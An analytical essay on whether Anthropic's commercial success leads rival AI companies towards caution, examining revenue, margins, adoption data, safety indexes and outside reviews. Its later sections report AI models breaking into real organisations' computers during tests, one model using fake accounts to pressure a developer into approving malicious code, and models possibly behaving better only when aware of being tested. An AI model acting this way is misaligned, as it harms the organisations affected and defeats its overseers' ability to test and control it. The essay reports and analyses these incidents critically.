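# Does the commercial success of a safety-focused AI company pull its rivals towards caution?

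## The claim and the steps it depends on

Anthropic is an American company that develops large AI models and sells access to them, mostly to businesses, under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, still lead it as chief executive and president. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not get on.

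Anthropic's founders wanted to study the dangers of the most capable AI models and thought they had to build such models to do it. That takes enormous computing power, which takes money, so they set up a business rather than a charity, as they explained in a 2023 profile in TIME. They chose to make it a public benefit corporation, whose board must weigh a stated social purpose against shareholders' interests. In practice, this makes it harder for investors to sue when the company puts another goal ahead of their returns. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a statement of its mission and values. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company, appoints four of the seven directors.

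On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the market valued the company at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. By the end of the month, its valuation had fallen considerably towards $1 trillion. Few companies have grown so fast, and Anthropic had said publicly from the start that its product might be catastrophic.

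### How the claim took shape

Anthropic's leaders have explained in several ways why a safety-focused AI company should exist. Dario Amodei put it loosely in 2023, when he told TIME that he hoped Anthropic's existence "causes other organizations to become more like us".

In May 2024, Amodei argued to Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a longer TIME profile, that the way his company competes could start a "race to the top" on safety. His main tool for this was the Responsible Scaling Policy, a published commitment not to release models above certain levels of capability until strong enough safeguards were ready. He hoped that it would press competitors to make similar promises and that governments would eventually write them into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then released similar policies. Amodei contrasts this with a "race to the bottom", in which, as Fortune (2025) summarised it, companies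 compete to release products as fast as they can without regard for the risks.

Jack Clark, another co-founder, gave Perrigo a much bolder version of the claim. He said Anthropic's essential bet was that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

As sales grew, the bolder version came up more often. In an interview with Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Amodei spoke of "synergies" between safety research and what business customers want. At a WIRED event that same month, Daniela Amodei compared AI safety tests to the crash tests that help to sell cars, and asked why a customer would "go with a competitor that is going to score lower on that". *WIRED* reported the remark in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Her position is most often summarised by saying that safety and commercial success are "correlated". That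 word appears in *How Anthropic Turned Safety into a Business Advantage*, an online summary of a CNBC programme, as the summary's own description of the founders' bet. Her own words at Stanford, in an interview that McDowell (2026) introduced, were if anything stronger. She said that the two had until recently been "100% in alignment", because businesses are risk-averse and do not want unpredictable models. But capabilities now advance so quickly, she added, that a tension has appeared between customers, who want a new model at once, and the company, which sometimes needs longer to make it safe.

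Her brother has been more willing to talk about the commercial disadvantages of focusing on safety. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said that Anthropic faces the same commercial pressure as everyone else and that its people "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff".

The current wording of the claim dates from September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had sought a middle way between abstaining and recklessness by showing that one can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and by making safety something AI companies compete on. Two months later, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan in nearly the same words that the aim was "to show that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". The spokesperson left out the essay's further argument that investment in risk prevention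 was no longer enough and that developers must slow the improvement of their models. Amodei evidently did not think the race to the top had been enough by itself.

In October, Amodei added a condition in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of the safety cause. Calvin had published a list of things Anthropic had done that looked to him like the conduct of any other company in the race. In the reply, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints in full, Amodei attributed much of that conduct to the strategy itself. He wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...", meaning among the few developers of the most capable models. This is plausible, because rivals are unlikely to copy the precautions of a firm that is losing. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) explains that a company at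 the frontier can hire the best safety researchers and get a hearing from lawmakers, and that its rivals can see that its practices work.

If influence depends on staying at the frontier, then whatever keeps Anthropic there counts as safety strategy, including the chip orders and the faster research. A company that only wanted to win would place the same orders, so an observer cannot tell from them whether a company is sincerely following the strategy.

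### Two versions and an opposite reading

The spokesperson and Clark make different claims, and people who discuss Anthropic confuse them. One is that caution did not stop the company from succeeding (the compatibility claim), and the other is that caution helped it win customers (the advantage claim). By using the word "possible", the spokesperson commits the company only to the compatibility claim. The remark about crash tests depends on the advantage claim.

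The difference between the compatibility and advantage versions matters most for what rivals should conclude. Amodei told Perrigo that AI companies were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. The careful company still makes money, so the compatibility version is true, but its rival has no reason to change because hurrying earns more whatever the other company does. Amodei said he wanted to alter the industry until "there is no prisoner's dilemma", and showing that a careful company can survive does not achieve that. Either caution has to be more profitable, as in the advantage version, or pressure has to come from outside the market,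 from regulators who now know what is feasible or engineers who prefer to work for the careful firm.

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same success. They argue that Anthropic set out to discipline a race and became one of its leaders, and that it gained and keeps that position by acting as race leaders do. It has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, set up a team to design its own chips, and sent Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law. Its models already lead about a quarter of its AI development tasks, which brings the next model sooner. Calvin's list includes all of these. In the critics' view, the company's warnings may be heartfelt, but they have not changed what it builds, and competitors learn that they can talk about catastrophe and keep accelerating.

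Several people who hold some form of this view come from inside the AI safety field. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's warning about a commercially driven race to the bottom but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it. A milder form of the view is as old as the claim. In 2024, Perrigo met critics who valued Anthropic's research but thought its frontier models increased the competitive pressure on everyone.

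Amodei replied to Calvin that the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business from before his call to slow down. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and some public statements better. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, which he thought far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

Two different accusations against Anthropic are treated as one. The first is that it succeeded because it behaved like its rivals, and that its caution was never worth much. The second is that it began as a cautious company and success changed it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the loosening of the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes the second accusation, saying that every step of the loosening "happened at a higher valuation".

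### Four steps

For Anthropic's success to have pulled its rivals towards caution, four things must be true.

1. The company succeeds. A collapse in sales would refute this, and so would revenue that never covers the cost of computing.
2. The company is more cautious than its rivals and pays for it. There are two ways to refute this step. One is to show that rivals take the same precautions. The other is to show that Anthropic's extra precautions cost it nothing.
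3. Caution did not prevent the success (compatibility), or it helped to bring the success about (advantage). Against the weaker form, one would have to show that the company prospered only by dropping precautions once they became expensive. Against the stronger, it is enough that customers bought for other reasons and would have bought the same product with fewer safeguards.
4. Rivals notice and become more cautious as a result. This fails if they carry on as before. It also fails if they do become more careful but for some other reason, such as a new law, or if what they copy is the product line.

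Both versions need all four steps, but they rely on them to different degrees. The compatibility version depends heavily on the cost in step 2, because a company that has given nothing up has not shown that caution is affordable. Step 3 then follows almost automatically, since if a company bore real costs and succeeded anyway, those costs did not prevent its success. This version is weakest at step 4, for the reason the prisoner's dilemma shows.

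In the advantage version, by contrast, step 4 looks easy, because rivals who see that safety sells will copy it to make money. Step 3 is harder, because it requires evidence that customers came for the safety. Kahn's article has a section headed "Safety leads to sales", but it also reports that Claude won business customers largely because it did better than rival models at the tasks they cared about, above all writing software. Customers who chose Claude for its code are not evidence for the advantage version, even if they also got a cautious supplier.

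Anthropic's defenders sometimes argue both that caution has cost the company money, which proves it is sincere, and that caution has made it money, which proves that caution pays. A single precaution can't have done both on balance over the same period, but different precautions can. A model that invents fewer facts is a better product, while a filter that refuses questions about dangerous viruses, and occasionally turns away a legitimate biologist, generally doesn't improve the product. Which argument an example supports therefore depends on the precaution it concerns.

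### What happens when the steps multiply

Each step can look likely while the conclusion is not. The chance that all four hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the chain:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If every factor is 0.8, which most people would call likely, the product is 0.41, so the conclusion is more likely to be false than true. Giving the factors different values lets readers see where each version is weak. The values in the table are invented, and readers can replace them with their own.

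| Step | Compatibility version | Advantage version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic succeeds | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. It is more cautious than its rivals, at a cost | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3. Caution did not prevent the success, or helped it | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4. Rivals become more cautious as a result | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All four | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The advantage version has the higher figure at step 2 because it requires only that the cost be smaller than the return. Raising step 1 from 0.95 to 1 increases the totals by less than two percentage points. Much of the public argument in late 2026 was about step 1, the size of the listing and the growth in sales, but on these numbers further evidence is least useful there.

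Anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into more steps and ignoring how the steps support one another, so each probability has to assume that the earlier steps hold. The product is the chance that this one route works. It doesn't include the chance that rivals might become more cautious because of legislation or a frightening accident. A one-in-three chance of success also doesn't make a strategy foolish if the stakes are as high as Anthropic believes.

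### One company, and what its success reveals

In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described the years since he left OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But the companies differed in more than their caution. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, while OpenAI built for hundreds of millions of consumers. Anthropic's models were unusually good at programming, and Amazon, an investor, offered them to customers of the world's largest cloud service. Any of these differences could account for Anthropic's sales, and with only one company on each side, there is no way to separate their effects from that of caution.

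The question is also subject to selection bias. People ask whether caution is compatible with success because a company that calls itself cautious became very large. If it had failed in 2023, few people would remember it or cite it as proof that caution makes companies fail. Caution will always appear compatible with success if only successful companies are considered.

The shortage of cases weakens the advantage version more than the compatibility version, because one case is enough to prove that safety and commercial success are compatible, while proving that safety helps requires some idea of what would have happened without it. Even proof of compatibility may not apply to a rival, whose own customers and debts affect whether it could afford the same precautions. There are also few cases for testing the last step, in which rivals become more cautious. Only a handful of companies build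 frontier models, and when OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks resembling Anthropic's, they may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure rather than to Anthropic. Dubach makes this point and concludes that the race-to-the-top claim is "harder to falsify than it looks".

The critics' best argument concerns the move from step 1 to step 2. They hold that if caution is a handicap, a company's success makes its promise to be careful less credible. Suppose a hundred start-ups make that promise, of which seventy keep it and thirty behave like everyone else. If one in ten of the careful companies succeeds and one in five of the others, there will be seven careful successes and six careless ones. The chance that a successful company is careful is then 7 in 13, or about 54%, compared with 70% for the whole group.

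If caution instead helps, so that one in five careful companies succeeds and one in ten of the rest, there are fourteen careful winners and three careless ones, and the chance that a successful company is careful rises to 82%. Anthropic's size is therefore evidence for or against its being careful, depending on whether caution helps or hurts a business, which is the question at step 3. People who already believe that caution helps will see the listing as vindication. Those who believe it hurts, including anyone who defends Anthropic by pointing to its sacrifices, should become slightly more suspicious of the company's caution with each record it sets.

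The charge that success changed the company needs a separate argument, because it concerns what happens after the company succeeds. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that when a listed company makes a decision that is good for safety and bad for profit, its share price reacts, and investors then have reason to press the company. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. A critic who makes this charge has to find precautions that weakened as the money arrived. A critic who thinks the caution was never sincere has to explain earlier decisions. For example, why would an insincere company have held back the first Claude for some months in 2022 while OpenAI launched ChatGPT? Perrigo estimated that this decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

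## How to measure the commercial success

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by about 10% in the number of paying businesses in one large sample, by 70% in revenue, and by 77% in one estimate of what companies spend on access to AI models. All three figures can be right because they measure different things, and Anthropic is succeeding by any of them. But some measures would be more useful than others to a rival working out whether it could afford Anthropic's precautions.

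### Revenue

AI companies often quote their run-rate revenue, which is their sales in a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a year. For a business growing as fast as Anthropic, this figure is much larger than what it has yet earned in a year. The research firm Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that the run-rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue for the whole of that year was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

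A run-rate is useful for spotting a change early. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Sacra puts it at $9 billion that December, $65 billion in July 2026 and $80 billion at the end of October. Growth slowed from about a third a month between December and July to about 7% a month afterwards.

Revenue is a poor guide to what customers have promised to spend. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explained that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the previous three months.

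Reported revenue is what a company earned over a period under accounting rules. Anthropic's third-quarter figure, $16.956 billion, comes from an amended S-1 described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It replaces the $16.8 billion that the company gave investors in mid-October. OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects its figures, which leaked to the press from its talks with investors. The two approximate figures in the table are calculated from reported growth rates. The rate for the earlier figure comes from *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese news report.

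| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, when its revenue grew by 144%. In the third quarter its growth slowed to 47%, about the same as OpenAI's, and it added $5.4 billion in revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Lower prices and discounts alone cost it about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

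### Sales through cloud partners

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon collects the money and keeps a fee. Anthropic books the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost, which is gross accounting. For some sales by its partners, OpenAI books only the share it receives, which is net accounting. Under accounting rules, the gross method is for the "principal" in a sale, roughly the party that sets the price and is responsible for the service. Anthropic says it is the principal.

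Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting on the draft S-1.

Restating Anthropic's third-quarter revenue on a net basis requires the share that came through cloud marketplaces and the fee rate paid to partners. The marketplace share was 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion, which Reuters calculated as 16 cents per dollar. The calculation below assumes that the share and the fee rate were unchanged in the third quarter.

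- Sales through partners: $16.96 billion × 0.48 = $8.14 billion
- Partners' fees: $8.14 billion × 0.16 = $1.30 billion
- Anthropic's net revenue: $16.96 billion − $1.30 billion = about $15.7 billion

Subtracting the partners' fees reduces Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from $7.0 billion to $5.7 billion, a drop of a little under a fifth. OpenAI is right that the difference runs to billions, since fees at this rate would total about $5.2 billion a year, but that is less than 8% of Anthropic's revenue. The partners would have to keep about 85 cents of every dollar to eliminate the lead.

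Converting OpenAI's revenue to the gross method instead could make a much bigger difference. Suppose $1 billion of its $10 billion is its share of partners' sales. If OpenAI receives 80 cents of each dollar, customers paid $1.25 billion and the gross method adds only $0.25 billion. If it receives 20 cents, customers paid $5 billion and the gross method adds $4 billion, which is more than half of Anthropic's lead. These inputs are invented because OpenAI publishes no accounts. OpenAI also probably couldn't call itself the principal when the partner keeps most of the money, since that partner is likely running the models itself. Anthropic very likely earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter on any consistent method, but nobody outside the two companies can say exactly how much more.

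### Operating margin

A company's operating margin is the share of its revenue left after operating costs such as staff, research and computing. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $17.5 billion and took in $17.0 billion, for an operating loss of $567 million and a margin of about −3%. In the second quarter it had an operating profit of $974 million, a margin of about 8%. That was its only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

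Anthropic prefers to quote its adjusted margin, which was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. This margin excludes share-based pay and, in the third quarter, $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. An earlier figure of 11%, which Mowshowitz took from Bloomberg, predates the amended filing.

OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109%, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The two companies may adjust for different things, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 124 percentage points.

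However, this gap is very recent. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). That loss was larger relative to revenue than OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Comparing the two companies' margins a year earlier would have given little reason to call Anthropic's business self-supporting.

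Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it was an accounting effect. The company had raised money with notes that convert into shares. As its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion.

More seriously, the margin leaves out future bills. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due by the end of September 2027. It attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Long contracts should therefore improve the margin if sales keep growing, but Anthropic will still owe much of what it has committed if they don't.

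### Adoption share

Ramp, an American company that handles card and invoice payments for businesses, can see which of its customers pay which AI companies. Every month it publishes the percentage of customers that pay each AI company any amount. The January figures are from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, the April figures from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist.

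| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

Ramp's data record actual payments, which makes them more reliable than asking managers what they use. But businesses that chose to use Ramp may well differ from American businesses in general. The data also probably miss many of the companies that buy Claude through a cloud service, because those companies pay Amazon or Google. If so, the data cover little of the channel that brings in almost half of Anthropic's revenue.

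Many businesses in the table pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it does not show a contest in which each customer picks one side. In January about 79% of Anthropic's customers in the sample were also paying OpenAI, and businesses were cancelling the two services at nearly the same rate, around 4% a month. Ramp concluded that OpenAI's customers were adding Anthropic as a second supplier. The overlap was still large in October, when the two companies' shares added up to 85.4% but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers.

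An adoption share also counts a business with one cheap subscription the same as one that spends millions. In October the median business in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, and the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200.

### Share of spending

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates each AI company's share of what businesses spend on API access, which lets their own software use a model. In its report on AI in large companies, *2026* (2026), Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

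Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe that Anthropic is winning. One of its earlier surveys covered 495 American decision-makers, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Menlo's 2026 market-share figures rest on a similar survey, they depend on which managers it asked and how well those managers knew their budgets.

Even so, revenue figures also suggest that Anthropic leads OpenAI among business customers, by at least as much as Menlo's numbers show. Businesses supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, which would be about $5 billion in the third quarter. Usage fees, which come largely from businesses, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue over nine months, or about $13 billion a quarter at the latest rate. These categories don't match exactly, and the two companies count partner sales differently. Menlo's numbers cover only API spending, not subscriptions such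 as those to ChatGPT, so they shouldn't be quoted as Anthropic's share of the whole AI market.

### How few customers the revenue depends on

Kharazian found that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data supply 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from the sample. Most of these businesses are venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. They are likely to cut their spending at the same time, for example if investors become less willing to fund start-ups.

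Anthropic's own accounts show less concentration, but large customers still supply most of its revenue. About 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. If a few hundred of the biggest spenders left, Anthropic's revenue would fall steeply but its adoption share would hardly change.

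Spending showed signs of leveling off in October. Among Ramp's customers, it grew by 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI, even though Anthropic's adoption share was still rising. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending was below its summer peak. The average price of model use had also fallen by 21% in a month. Adoption of SpaceXAI, a third competitor, had risen from 4.1% of businesses to 6.3%.

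### Market value

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, while the company was still private. Its shares were priced at $83 for the listing on 19 November and opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Two weeks later they were just below $83, about a quarter less than the opening price. On Friday 4 December they rose 11% to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

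Anthropic's total value depends on which shares are counted. A value of $2 trillion at the opening price implies about 18 billion shares, which would make the company worth about $1.65 trillion on 4 December. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a value of $1.27 trillion when the price was $96 on the first day. That implies about 13 billion shares, or a value of about $1.2 trillion on 4 December.

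Reported values of Anthropic may differ partly because the company has several classes of shares, including non-voting shares held mainly by business partners (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Some share counts also include unexercised options and other rights to shares. Reports in late November of a value near $1 trillion probably used a narrower count than the $1.75 trillion reported on the first day, so comparing the two exaggerates the fall.

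OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Whether investors value Anthropic more highly than OpenAI therefore depends partly on how one counts the shares.

### Which measure should persuade a rival

Market value is the weakest evidence that a company can afford to be cautious, because it reflects what investors expect to happen later. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in the S-1 as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. Investors who buy the shares for that reason are betting on faster AI progress, so rivals would learn nothing from their investment about what caution costs a company.

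Revenue and adoption are better evidence, but a company can raise both by selling below cost. For the advantage version of the claim, the most informative figure would be the split in spending among businesses that already pay both the safety-focused company and a rival, since they can compare the products and move money easily. Even that split would not establish why they preferred one to the other.

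For the compatibility version, operating margin matters most, because it is the only one of the six measures that includes the cost of precautions. Safety researchers' salaries and the computing used for tests count as expenses, and sales lost because of strict filters or delayed releases reduce revenue. The unadjusted margin, which counts pay in shares as an expense, is better, since a rival would also have to pay its safety staff in shares. A careful company that stays profitable for several years has shown that it can afford its precautions as a whole, even if outsiders can't tell what each one costs.

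A rival judging Anthropic's margin would still have to allow for some money that stricter enforcement would have cost Anthropic. The company estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A good margin also doesn't force rivals to follow. OpenAI loses more than it earns and can still raise billions, so its managers may feel little pressure from a competitor's profits until investors begin to ask for profits too.

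Anthropic's record on this measure is short. It has had one quarter of unadjusted profit, while it was growing by 144%, and it has yet to pay for most of the computing it has contracted to buy.

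## How to check the company's caution and what it cost

Anthropic's operating margin is a guide to what caution costs only if the company is more cautious than its rivals. Its reputation can't establish that, because a company can build a safety brand from essays, interviews and published policies, which cost very little compared with delaying a product. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The index did not include Anthropic in that criticism, but the finding is a reason to discount what any AI company says about itself.

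It is better to ask what outsiders found when they looked, and what the company gave up.

### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, assessed Anthropic several times in 2026. Its October review dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the dangers of its own models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that the company raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions.

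Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they had a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have formed from the public evidence alone.

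This only weakly supports the claim that Anthropic is cautious. If its models are safe because they are limited, the company can't take much credit, and the safety will disappear as the models improve.

The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not remove anything, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers who see only the reviews a company has allowed should trust the favourable ones a little less.

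METR had much more access for its next assessment, of the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

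Readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would withhold such information whether it feared a race or was protecting trade secrets. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Claude's critique of the August report, which noted that Anthropic had also entirely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

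Anthropic is willing to let outsiders examine it, but so are some of its rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside those companies.

### How the safety index ranks the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison available. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first overall and led in five areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more diverse outside testers.

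The AI Safety Index gives every company low grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists their underlying scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where 4 is an A and 3 is a B. Anthropic was about as far ahead of OpenAI as it was short of a B. No company did better than C− in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI.

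The index is some evidence that Anthropic is more cautious than its rivals, but it measures what companies write down better than what they do. Reviewers can give more credit to a company that publishes detailed policies, and as eWEEK points out, the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use. The reviewers also chose their own weights, so a different panel might have put the leading companies closer together or further apart.

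The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, eight weeks before Anthropic disclosed its most embarrassing failure of practice.

### Models that broke into real systems

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during three cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as is normal in such tests.

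Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for further cases. Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a batch of transcripts that this search had missed, and it contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which an initial scan had found signs of internet access, and it found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

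The fourth incident happened in January, so Anthropic did not know for about seven months that a Claude model had broken into somebody's systems. The same outside partner had built all four tests. A careful company should have confirmed that the tests were sealed off before using them to run models without safeguards.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is less flattering and more convincing, because a misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet but not why it carried on.

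A separate incident supports the later account. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because of their awareness of being tested. If awareness of testing is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

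CNN (August 2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, reported similar break-ins by rivals' models. But it is hard to rank companies by such incidents, because the number a company discloses depends on how many dangerous tests it runs, how hard it looks and how much it is willing to admit. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will tend to look worse than one that searches none. Still, Anthropic's incidents show that its everyday practice fell short of its reputation. Its response was more thorough than its prevention had been, and raising its own risk rating three months before selling shares to the public must have been inconvenient. The Next Web reports that senior people inside the company argued on both sides of that decision.

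### When a sacrifice is good evidence

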